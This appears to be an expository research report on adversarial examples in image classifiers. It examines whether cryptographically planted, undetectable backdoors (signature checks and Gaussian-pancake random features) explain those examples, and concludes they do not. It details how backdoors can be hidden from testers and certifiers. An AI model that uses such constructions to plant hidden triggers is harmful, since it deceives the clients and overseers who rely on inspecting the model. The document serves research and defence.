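# Do cryptographic backdoors explain adversarial examples in ordinarily trained neural networks?

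## Adversarial examples and what an explanation of them must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier's answer changes, although the right answer does not. For example, a neural network (a program that computes its answer through layers of weighted sums, with weights learned from labelled examples) correctly classifies a photograph of a cat. Someone then adds a pattern to the pixels that is too faint for a person to notice, and the network classifies the photograph as a truck, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the effect and named it. Researchers have since developed many attacks and defences, but they still disagree about the cause.

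### The definition, and what counts as small

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $\varepsilon$ for a size limit. A change $\delta$ makes $x+\delta$ an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\leq\varepsilon .$$

The definition works only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough that $x+\delta$ still deserves the label $y$, which the formula itself does not ensure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

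The subscript $p$ denotes the measure of size. Most work uses the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. Under a limit of 8/255, an attacker may change every colour value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A third measure, usually written $L_0$ although it is not strictly a norm, counts the coordinates that changed, regardless of how much. Attacks on images often count whole pixels instead. For example, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) allows changes to only 5 or 10 pixels when it attacks an ordinary classifier of small colour photographs.

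A value of $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the input. CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colours, which gives 3,072 numbers, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. A uniformly mid-grey image has Euclidean length $0.5\sqrt{3072}\approx 27.7$. Moving every coordinate by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 1.7, or 6% of the grey image's length. For comparison, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that two random points in this space have an expected squared distance of 512, so they are roughly 22.6 apart.

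The relative size of a perturbation also depends on the dimension. An $L_2$ limit of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, is about 1.8% of the grey image's length. For a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 numbers, the same limit is under 0.3% of the length of a grey image that size. In several of the theorems that bear on adversarial examples, a perturbation is called "small" as the dimension grows, so one has to check each time what it is small compared with.

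### Finding them, and training against them

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest $\delta$ that makes the network output a chosen wrong class while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. They solved this optimisation problem approximately with a general-purpose numerical optimiser, which worked but was slow.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. Training a network already requires a loss $L$, a number that says how wrong the answer is, and a cheap procedure for computing how the loss changes with each weight. The same procedure also gives the gradient with respect to the input, that is, how the loss would change if each pixel became a little brighter. The attacker computes this once, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises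 the loss:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

They derived the step from their view that networks are too nearly linear, but the method works whether or not one accepts the derivation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a step of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, raised the error rate of one fairly strong network to 89.4%. People still read the altered digits easily, because MNIST pixels are practically either ink or blank. They also show a large photograph classifier mislabeling an image after a step of $\varepsilon=0.007$, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

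Repeating the step makes a stronger attack. In projected gradient descent the attacker starts at a random point within the allowed distance of $x$, takes a small signed step of size $\alpha$, and, if the step has left the allowed region $x+S$, moves back to the nearest point inside it:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $\Pi$ denotes the step of moving back. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, so such a search could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height, and the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks may exist where gradients do not lead.

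Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training data. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

In practice, one attacks the current network on each batch of images, updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the clean ones, and then attacks again, because the old perturbations no longer suit the new weights. Goodfellow and colleagues did an early version of this with their one-step attack, training on a mix of clean and attacked images, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained instead on digits with $\pm\varepsilon$ added at random to each pixel still got 86.2% of the attacked ones wrong. Mądry and colleagues found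 that at larger $\varepsilon$, a network trained with the one-step attack can learn to resist only the perturbations that the single step produces and have no resistance to repeated steps. Their own training used seven projected steps per image. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack at 8/255. The same architecture trained normally classified 95.2% of clean images correctly.

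Models have become more robust since then, but even the best are still less accurate under attack than on clean images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack. In a copy of the table from April 2026, the top model has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy (the share of test images it classifies correctly under attack) of 73.71%. The model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it as number one. An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

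The 73.71% figure needs two qualifications. First, robust models have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, and the gap is larger than the leaderboard's own baseline suggests. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the CIFAR-10 entries at this limit with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the entries' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average. Second, as Salvatore and colleagues explain, every such score is an upper bound, because "robust" here means that the attacks failed, and a better attack may succeed. For example, Bunzel gives 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, but RobustBench has lowered that model's score to 73.10% after a further attack, which is why it now ranks second.

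### Five facts

An explanation of adversarial examples must account for the experimental results so far. The first four items concern ordinarily trained networks, and nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

1. Nearly every input has one. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every sample they tried. The 0.0% on RobustBench says much the same about a modern network and its whole test set.
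2. A few gradient steps find it. The attacker needs the network's weights, or a good substitute for them, and a little computing time. No secret comes into it. An efficient search of this sort is a *keyless attack*, and the term will matter once secrets do come into it.
3. It is small, on CIFAR-10 about 6% of the length of a typical image at the usual $L_\infty$ limit, and sometimes far less.
4. It often transfers: an adversarial example made for one network also fools another which somebody trained separately, even with a different architecture or on different training images. "Often" is the right word, since the rate depends heavily on the pair of networks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept about 86% accuracy on perturbations made for an ordinarily trained copy of itself.
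5. Adversarial training reduces the problem without removing it. On CIFAR-10 it has taken robust accuracy from zero to a little under three quarters, at a distance where people have no trouble at all.

An account that fits one or two of these items is easy to find. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in pockets of extremely low probability, which a test set almost never hits, but which are so densely scattered that there is one near virtually every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. This fits the first and third items well, but it doesn't explain why two networks should share their pockets, or why following the gradient should lead straight into one.

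### What cryptographers mean by "indistinguishable"

Mądry and colleagues compare their gradient-following attacker to the adversary in cryptography, whose only limit is that its computation must be feasible. The constructions discussed here use the cryptographic adversary itself, not just an analogy to it, which requires a few definitions.

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's running time against a security parameter $n$, such as the length of a secret key in bits. An algorithm is *efficient*, or runs in *polynomial time*, if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of $n$. With $n=128$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs about two million, while one that tries every possible key needs $2^{128}$, or more than $10^{38}$, which is too many to finish in practice.

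A quantity is *negligible* if, as $n$ grows, it eventually drops below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $1/n^{10}$ is not. The standard is this strict because an efficient attacker can try polynomially many times, and a negligible chance of success stays negligible over that many tries.

Now take two distributions $P$ and $Q$, and a test $T$ that receives a sample from one of them and outputs 0 or 1. The test's *advantage* is how differently it behaves on the two:

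$$\big|\Pr[T(P)=1]-\Pr[T(Q)=1]\big| .$$

If every efficient test has negligible advantage, $P$ and $Q$ are *computationally indistinguishable*. If every test has negligible advantage, no matter how long it runs, they are *statistically indistinguishable*. The largest advantage that any test can reach is called the *total variation distance* and equals $\tfrac12\sum_z|P(z)-Q(z)|$. Statistically indistinguishable distributions are therefore almost the same, while computationally indistinguishable ones may differ greatly in ways that no efficient test can detect.

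The gap between the two can be as wide as possible. Let $Q$ be a string of 256 fair coin flips. For $P$, flip only 128 coins and feed the result to a pseudorandom generator, a fixed public program that stretches 128 bits into 256. The generator has at most $2^{128}$ possible outputs, out of $2^{256}$ strings. Consider the property "some input to the generator produces this string". A sample from $P$ has it always, and a sample from $Q$ has it with probability at most $2^{-128}$, so the total variation distance is almost 1, its maximum. Yet the obvious way of checking the property is to run through all $2^{128}$ inputs, and if the generator is a good one, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. (Nobody has proved that good generators exist. Cryptographers assume it, on the evidence of decades of failed attempts to break the candidates.)

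So two computationally indistinguishable distributions must agree, up to a negligible difference, on how often any efficiently checkable property occurs, but they may disagree completely on a property that no efficient test can check. To apply this to classifiers, let $P$ and $Q$ be two training procedures. Each yields a distribution over trained networks, because training involves random choices. The question is then whether an efficient test can check that a network has an adversarial example near every input.

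### The question

Cryptographers have shown that an honestly trained classifier can have a backdoored counterpart that no efficient test can distinguish from it. Anyone who holds the secret key can make the counterpart misclassify any input by changing that input slightly. This *non-robust twin* therefore has an adversarial example near every input, which resembles the first of the five facts. The resemblance does not by itself show that the twin explains adversarial examples in ordinary networks.

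Those are the examples that need explaining. Here, a "natural adversarial example" means an adversarial example, as defined by the formula above, of a network that somebody trained honestly and in which nobody planted anything. Other researchers use the phrase for unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong, such as an animal against an unusual background. This report does not cover those photographs.

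The cryptographic explanation competes with several established ones. Salvatore and colleagues mention local linearity, reliance on features that predict the label but are easily disrupted, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Another line of work holds that robust classifiers exist but take too long to learn. Deciding among these explanations is hard because, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, justifying a claim about the cause would often require examining the entire neighbourhood of an input, in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cryptographic result is appealing because it is a theorem, but it concerns what someone with a secret key can do to a network. The question is whether it also explains natural adversarial examples, which can be found within a few gradient steps in networks that have no key.

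## How cryptography gives a robust classifier a vulnerable counterpart that looks the same

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) constructed the vulnerable counterpart in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, while studying whether a client can trust a model that someone else trained. Many organisations lack the computing power or expertise to train a model, so they pay a supplier to do it. In the paper's running example, a bank orders a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest supplier could deliver one that is accurate on every case the bank tries, and then sell applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request. The bank can measure accuracy on held-out cases, but it is much less obvious whether any feasible test would reveal such a mechanism.

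### What counts as an undetectable backdoor

Let **Train** be the honest training algorithm. It takes labelled examples and some random numbers, and outputs a classifier $h$ that assigns each input to one of two classes, $+1$ or $-1$. A backdoor for **Train** consists of two further efficient algorithms. **Backdoor** also trains a classifier, $\tilde h$, but outputs a secret key along with it. **Activate** takes an input $x$ and the key, and outputs a nearby input $x'$ which $\tilde h$ puts in the other class:

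$$\|x'-x\|\leq\gamma\quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x).$$

If $\tilde h$ classified $x$ correctly, $x'$ is an adversarial example. The key holder can compute it directly with **Activate**, without searching for it.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for any data, the classifiers from **Train** and **Backdoor** are computationally indistinguishable. The two main versions of this definition differ in what the tester can access. *Black-box undetectability* means that no efficient tester can tell the classifiers apart by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. *White-box undetectability* means that no efficient tester can tell them apart even after reading the classifier's complete description, including every weight.

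Accuracy is easy to check on fresh examples, so under either version the accuracies of $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ at most negligibly. Inputs that trigger the backdoor therefore practically never appear in ordinary data.

### A signature check beside the classifier

The construction that works for every classifier uses digital signatures. The owner of a signature scheme generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. With the signing key, she can compute a signature, which is a string of bits, for any message. Anyone with the verification key can check it. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The existence of one-way functions is about the weakest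 assumption on which cryptography can be based.

Now take any classifier $h$ whose inputs are strings of $d$ bits, and a scheme whose signatures have $n$ bits, with $n+1<d$. Read each input as three parts, $x=(r,t,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the last $n$ bits, $t$ is a single bit before them and $r$ is the rest. The backdoored classifier is

$$\tilde h(r,t,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^t & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (r,t),\\ h(r,t,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

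The backdoor key is the signing key. To control the classifier's answer on a given input, its holder leaves $r$ unchanged, sets $t$ to 0 or 1 according to the class she wants, signs $(r,t)$ and writes the signature into the last $n$ places. This changes at most $n+1$ bits, so the new input is within Euclidean distance $\sqrt{n+1}$ of the original, however long the input is.

On images, the change that activates the backdoor can be very small. Suppose the signature has 2,000 bits and the trainer reserves the lowest bit of 2,001 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture for $t$ and $\sigma$. Activating the backdoor then changes each of those values by at most one brightness step out of 255. The perturbation has Euclidean length at most 0.18, about a tenth of the length that the usual $L_\infty$ limit allows.

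Without the signing key, no efficient search can find an input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ. By the definition of $\tilde h$, every such input contains a valid signature, so a search that found one would have forged a signature, which the security of the scheme rules out. Reading the code of $\tilde h$ doesn't help, because the code contains only the verification key, and the scheme is secure against attackers who have that key. The argument also covers gradient-following attacks, because they are efficient searches.

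The construction works for every classifier because the argument doesn't depend on the internals of $h$, the data or how $h$ was trained. If $h$ is a neural network, $\tilde h$ can be one too, since layers of threshold units can carry out any logical computation, including signature verification. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature scheme whose verification fits into four layers, so a network that already has at least four gets no deeper.

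Further training may not remove the mechanism either. On inputs without a valid signature, the part of the network that checks signatures outputs a constant zero. In most natural versions, the gradient with respect to its weights is therefore zero, so gradient descent does not change them.

This backdoor is black-box undetectable, but it has not been proved white-box undetectable. Someone who inspects the network may notice a signature check running beside the classifier, which a network without the backdoor would not have. The backdoor is, however, *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing many inputs paired with their backdoored versions does not help anyone without the key to make a new backdoored input.

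### A key that flips every cosine

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a particular kind of network, in which the honest algorithm itself draws many weights at random. A random features network has a first layer that the trainer draws at random and then freezes. Only the weights after it come from the data. In the version known as random Fourier features, the classifier is

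$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Each $g_i$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The inner product $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Each cosine is one feature of the input. Training chooses the weights $w_i$ using any efficient method for fitting a linear classifier to the features.

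Suppose there is a vector $k$ whose inner product with every $g_i$ lies halfway between two integers, so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle=j_i+\tfrac12$ for some integer $j_i$. Adding $k$ to an input then changes the $i$-th feature to

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)+2\pi j_i+\pi\big)=-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big),$$

because whole turns leave a cosine unchanged and a half turn reverses its sign. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does, and so does the answer. This holds for every $x$ and for any weights $w_i$ whatsoever. Even a training method that makes the last layer provably resistant to small changes in the features gives no protection, because the key moves the whole list of features to its exact opposite.

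In the actual construction, the inner products are only very close to halfway, within $d^{-b}$ for a constant $b$ that the trainer can choose, so the sum becomes its negative plus a small error. To ensure the error can't undo the flip, the proof assumes that the original sum is never too close to zero on valid inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues call this requirement ironic, since inputs near the decision boundary are the easiest for ordinary attacks to flip.

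The dishonest trainer first picks a random vector $k$, then draws each $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution restricted to vectors whose inner product with $k$ is close to halfway between integers. An honest trainer's $g_i$ would practically never all meet this condition for a $k$ fixed beforehand. The dishonest trainer's vectors, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes", fall into thin, parallel, evenly spaced layers along the direction of $k$ and are plain Gaussian in the directions at right angles to it. The layers are so close together that the mean and variance along $k$ are almost exactly those of an ordinary Gaussian. A tester who looks for a direction with unusual variance, as several published backdoor detectors do, will therefore find nothing. Someone who knew $k$ could compute the inner products and see the layers at once.

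### The assumption that hides the key

Finding the layers without $k$ is hard if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced it. The solver receives many pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian vector and $z$ is a number between 0 and 1. Either every $z$ is purely random, or there is a secret unit vector $s$ such that

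$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

with a fixed scale $\gamma$ and a little Gaussian noise $e$. The task is to decide which. If one keeps only the pairs with $z$ close to $\tfrac12$, their vectors $y$ form exactly the pancakes that the trainer needs, with $k=\gamma s$.

The evidence that this is hard comes from lattices. A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding and subtracting whole multiples of some given vectors, and short vectors in it are hard to find when it has many dimensions. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for their problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of the short-vector problem on every lattice. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gives a version of the argument that needs no quantum computer. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on such lattice problems. The pancakes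 have other uses too, including new public-key encryption schemes, which *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) lists alongside the backdoors.

White-box undetectability follows from a short argument, because the backdoored and honest networks differ only in how the $g_i$ are drawn. Suppose an efficient test could tell the two kinds of network apart. Given a batch of vectors that are either plain Gaussian or pancakes, one could use them as the $g_i$, train the last layer in the normal way and run the test on the finished network. The result would reveal which kind they were, so the procedure would efficiently solve a problem that is widely believed to be infeasible.

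The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and alters only the random draw. Even publishing the random numbers she used would not expose her. This protection is only computational, because a tester with unlimited time could search for $k$. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) presents a different kind of backdoor that no tester can reliably detect, however long it runs.

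Unlike in the signature version, anyone who sees an input and its backdoored version can subtract them to recover the key, because **Activate** adds the same vector $k$ to every input. This construction also depends on the first layer staying frozen, but in most networks gradient descent changes that layer too. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the pancakes could survive that training.

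### The same idea with ordinary activation functions

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second white-box construction for a network with one layer of random ReLU features. The ReLU, a much more common activation function than the cosine, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The honest classifier averages the features $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i,x\rangle)$ and compares the average with a threshold. The dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution with slightly more variance in one secret direction, which involves only a few coordinates. Detecting such a direction is the sparse PCA problem (principal component analysis looks for the directions in which data vary most). Its hardness follows from a popular conjecture that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected nodes in a random graph. Adding a multiple of the secret direction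 to an input spreads the values $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ more widely. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average rises past the threshold.

This result is weaker. The backdoor pushes inputs only into the positive class, and the proof is a sketch. The change affects few coordinates, but it is comparable in length to the input itself. It is also not clear that the key is needed, because doubling an input doubles every one of these features, so anyone can raise their average by making the input larger. The construction does show that the hiding trick is not limited to cosines.

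### A robust classifier and its non-robust twin

Goldwasser and colleagues consider an ideal training algorithm whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. They conclude that if the algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, these robust classifiers have non-robust counterparts that no efficient test can tell apart from them. They describe this as a major obstacle to certifying that a given classifier is robust, whether or not its supplier is honest.

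An efficient certifier would be a fast program that reads a classifier and approves it only if it has no adversarial examples. It would never approve a vulnerable counterpart. If it approved a noticeable share of the robust originals, it would distinguish them from their counterparts, which undetectability rules out. It would therefore have to reject nearly all of the robust classifiers as well.

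They add that the reasoning covers any robust training algorithm, including future ones. This is true for testers who can only query the classifier, because the signature construction works with every training procedure. For testers who can read the weights, it is true only if the algorithm has a white-box undetectable backdoor, and some algorithms can't have one. If the honest classifiers are simple enough for an efficient program to verify their robustness from the weights, that program will also detect any vulnerable counterpart. The cosine and ReLU networks have white-box undetectable backdoors, but nobody has shown that honestly trained ones are free of adversarial examples.

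A later paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), partly closes this gap. It allows any training method and obtains backdoors that are both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. But the honest trainer must also obfuscate her network, that is, rewrite it so that its code reveals as little as possible beyond what it computes. That step would also scramble any information a certifier might have read from the weights. As Bogdanov and colleagues object, the honest networks in this setting are rather contrived, and the obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use.

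A user can still make a suspect model safer without knowing whether it has a backdoor. For models that output a number between $-1$ and $1$, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, which adds separate random noise to many copies of the input and averages the model's outputs. The averaged output can't change abruptly over distances much smaller than the noise, whoever trained the model. More noise protects against larger perturbations but reduces accuracy. A trainer who knows the noise level in advance can also plant a backdoor that uses a perturbation too large for the averaging to protect against.

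### Four claimed differences from natural adversarial examples

The vulnerable counterpart's adversarial examples meet the same definition as natural ones, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the two kinds are qualitatively different and give four reasons.

1. *They exist even when the honest trainer is robust.* An adversarial trainer can plant them in a model that looks just like the output of an algorithm guaranteed to produce no adversarial examples.
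2. *They need a key.* Anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example, while only the trainer and those she trusts can use the backdoor. This is a claim about what outsiders cannot do, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 analysis did not establish it in general: in the cosine construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder.
3. *They survive verified training.* Cryptographic proof systems could let a supplier demonstrate that she ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. She could still plant the backdoor through the random numbers, unless the client supplies them or checks how she drew them.
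4. *They need a much smaller perturbation.* With $d$ input coordinates, the backdoor needs a change of about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon>0$, against about $\sqrt d$ for a natural adversarial example.

The $\sqrt d$ in the last claim, unlike the other quantity, comes from theorems about high-dimensional geometry. By these theorems, a random input is very likely to lie within a distance of order $\sqrt d$ from the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. This is an upper limit on the distance an attacker needs, and it was not measured on trained networks.

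The $d^\epsilon$ comes from a modification of the cosine construction. The hardness proof requires the key's length to be at least twice the square root of the number of coordinates it occupies. A key spread over all $d$ coordinates would have length at least $2\sqrt d$, which is no improvement. The trainer therefore hides the pancakes in only $d^{1/c}$ randomly chosen coordinates, for a constant $c$ of her choice, and draws the remaining coordinates of each $g_i$ honestly. The key is zero outside the chosen coordinates and has length $2d^{1/(2c)}$.

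For a 224-by-224 colour image, $d=150{,}528$ and $\sqrt d$ is about 388. With $c=2$, the key occupies 388 coordinates and has length 39. With $c=5$, its length falls to 6.6, but it occupies only 11 coordinates, and the security proof then rests on lattice problems in 11 dimensions, which are easy to solve. The theorem describes what happens as $d$ grows without limit, but at the size of a real image, shortening the key makes it less well hidden. Using fewer coordinates also doesn't reduce the change in each one, which is typically 2 in units where the entries of $g_i$ have variance 1. Whether a person would overlook that change depends on how the inputs are scaled.

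## What the vulnerable counterpart implies about the honestly trained network

The backdoored counterpart shows that a network can classify 95% of test images correctly even when nearly every one of those images has a misclassified neighbour. This is surprising because a network that accurate seems to have learned roughly where the classes lie. The counterpart is as accurate as the honest network because the inputs that trigger its backdoor almost never appear in the data, yet every input has such a trigger close by.

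### Accurate on the data, vulnerable everywhere

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a warm-up construction that needs no cryptography, only a checksum. The trainer divides the $d$ coordinates of the input into $n$ groups, with $n$ much smaller than $d$, and picks a random target bit for each group. The network counts the non-negative coordinates in each group and checks whether the count is odd or even. If all $n$ results match their targets, the sign of one reserved coordinate decides the answer. Otherwise the network gives the answer it would have given without the checksum.

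For any given input, the chance that all the results match is $2^{-n}$. But someone who knows the targets can correct each group by reversing the sign of one coordinate, and so can always choose the answer with at most $n+1$ changes. With $n=50$ and the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image (shifted so that mid-grey is zero), a test set of 10,000 images would contain a trigger with probability about $10^{-11}$, even though any image can be turned into a trigger with at most 51 sign changes.

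The checksum network has exactly the low-probability pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined, so their explanation is at least coherent. Measuring accuracy on more data doesn't help to find these pockets, because a tester would need around $2^{50}$ images to expect to find a single trigger.

The checksum network accounts for the first and third of the five facts (nearly every input has an adversarial example, and the perturbation is small), but anyone who inspects the network can read off its secret targets. Cryptography hides the targets, which makes the construction a poorer match for natural adversarial examples, because a few gradient steps can find those.

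The counterpart's weakness helps explain adversarial examples in ordinary networks only if there is reason to think that the honest network shares it. Indistinguishability alone does not provide that reason, because two networks can have different properties even when no efficient test can tell them apart.

### Which properties carry over

The correct version of this inference is narrower. Let $T$ be an efficient algorithm that reads a classifier and outputs 1 if the classifier has some property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the backdoor is white-box undetectable. Then

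$$\big|\Pr[T(h)=1]-\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]\big|\ \text{ is negligible,}$$

where $h$ is the honest network, $\tilde h$ is the backdoored one, and the probabilities cover the random choices in training and in $T$. The proof takes one step. If the difference were not negligible, $T$ would itself be an efficient test that tells the two kinds of network apart, and white-box undetectability means that there is no such test. For a backdoor that is only black-box undetectable, the same argument works if $T$ just queries the classifier.

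The transfer rule is that any property an efficient algorithm can check occurs equally often in both networks, up to a negligible difference. Accuracy is such a property, because $T$ can draw a thousand fresh labelled examples and output 1 if the classifier gets at least 940 right.

Now consider the property that makes the counterpart vulnerable:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\leq\gamma \text{ and } \tilde h(x')\neq\tilde h(x).$$

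Checking a proposed $x'$ takes two runs of the network. Showing that an input has no such neighbour requires excluding every point in a region with thousands of dimensions, and the property concerns all inputs at once. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that decides it for neural networks in general. The proof requires such an algorithm as $T$, so without one the vulnerability need not carry over. Indistinguishability is consistent with the honest network having an adversarial example near every input. It is also consistent with the network having none, but in that case no efficient algorithm can check the property on these networks.

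(Statistical indistinguishability would be different. The proof would then work for a $T$ of any running time, and every property would carry over, up to the distance between the two distributions. This is why the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, whose backdoor is statistically undetectable, calls for separate treatment.)

The backdoored cosine network always has a single vector $k$ that reverses all the features at once, and the honest one almost certainly has none. No efficient test can detect this difference, but a rough count, which is not in the paper, shows why the honest network is so unlikely to have such a vector. To reverse feature $i$, $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ must lie within $d^{-b}$ of halfway between two consecutive integers, which happens with probability about $d^{-b}$ for a random $g_i$. A given $k$ therefore reverses all $m$ features with probability about $d^{-bm}$.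 Among vectors no longer than $2\sqrt d$, there are about $d^{(b+1)d}$ candidates that differ enough to matter. In the theorem, $b$ is more than 10 and $m$ is at least of order $d\log d$, so the expected number of working candidates, $d^{(b+1)d-bm}$, is practically zero.

### What an attacker without the key finds

The transfer rule implies that any efficient keyless attack $A$, such as projected gradient descent, must succeed on the honest network about as often as on the backdoored one, though it does not determine whether adversarial examples exist in the honest network. The attack can be turned into a test that draws a labelled example $(x,y)$, runs $A$ on the classifier to obtain $x'$, and outputs 1 if $x'$ is within the allowed distance of $x$ and the classifier does not label it $y$. This test is efficient whenever $A$ is, so the transfer rule applies to it.

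Gradient attacks work practically as well on the honest network, which has no backdoor, as on the backdoored one. If they break every image on the backdoored network, they also break practically every image on the honest network. They therefore exploit something that both networks have, such as the architecture, the data or the training method. The key holder's **Activate** algorithm is an exception because it takes the backdoor key as an input, which gradient attacks don't have and which doesn't exist for the honest network.

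The signature construction is only known to be black-box undetectable, so the rule directly covers only attacks that query the model. A short argument extends it to attacks that read the weights. Suppose $A$ succeeds on signature-backdoored networks. An attacker who faces an honest network $h$ can generate a fresh pair of signature keys, attach the signature check to $h$, and run $A$ on the result without giving it the signing key. Since $A$ can't forge a signature, the $x'$ it returns contains no valid one. The modified network and $h$ therefore give the same answer on $x'$, so $x'$ is an adversarial example for $h$. Goldwasser and colleagues also substitute fresh keys in their proof that the backdoor is non-replicable.

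RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 0.0% under attack, and its top model, which was adversarially trained, scores 73.71%. If someone added a signature check to both models, their scores would not change, because the leaderboard's attacks would never find a valid signature. But the holder of the signing key could make either model misclassify any image. Adversarial training therefore improves resistance to keyless attacks without limiting what the key holder can do.

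The signature backdoor also fails to reproduce transfer between models. Natural adversarial examples often fool a separately trained network, but a signature is valid under only one verification key. An input signed for one network therefore triggers nothing in an honest network or in one with a different key.

### Robust and fragile classifiers both have counterparts

The signature theorem holds for every training procedure, so it is a strong warning about backdoors but does little to explain adversarial examples in honestly trained networks. In a toy problem, each input is a string of 10,000 bits, at least 80% of which agree, and the label is the majority bit. A classifier that takes a majority vote is always right on these strings, and it stays right after any 2,999 bits are changed. Adding a check for 2,000-bit signatures leaves the classifier just as accurate in any feasible test, but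 it lets the key holder reverse the answer on any string by changing at most 2,001 bits.

The majority vote and an ordinary image classifier both have vulnerable counterparts. The majority vote is perfectly robust at that distance, but gradient attacks fool the image classifier on every test image. Having a vulnerable counterpart therefore can't be the reason the image classifier is fragile. An explanation of natural adversarial examples should identify what the image classifier has that the majority vote lacks, or at least account for why adversarial training helps.

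The theorem applies to classifiers that are not vulnerable, such as the majority vote, as well as to trained networks. So even if all trained networks are vulnerable, the theorem does not explain why just by applying to all of them. The vulnerable classifier it describes is also a different one, which somebody would have to build by adding something to the original.

White-box undetectable backdoors are known for far fewer training procedures, so knowing that a procedure admits one might be more informative. But the known cases don't separate fragile networks from robust ones. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* calls it unlikely that arbitrary training procedures admit such backdoors, but its theorem covers any training method followed by obfuscation, whether the method produces robust or fragile networks. The cosine theorem also holds however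 the trainer fits the last layer.

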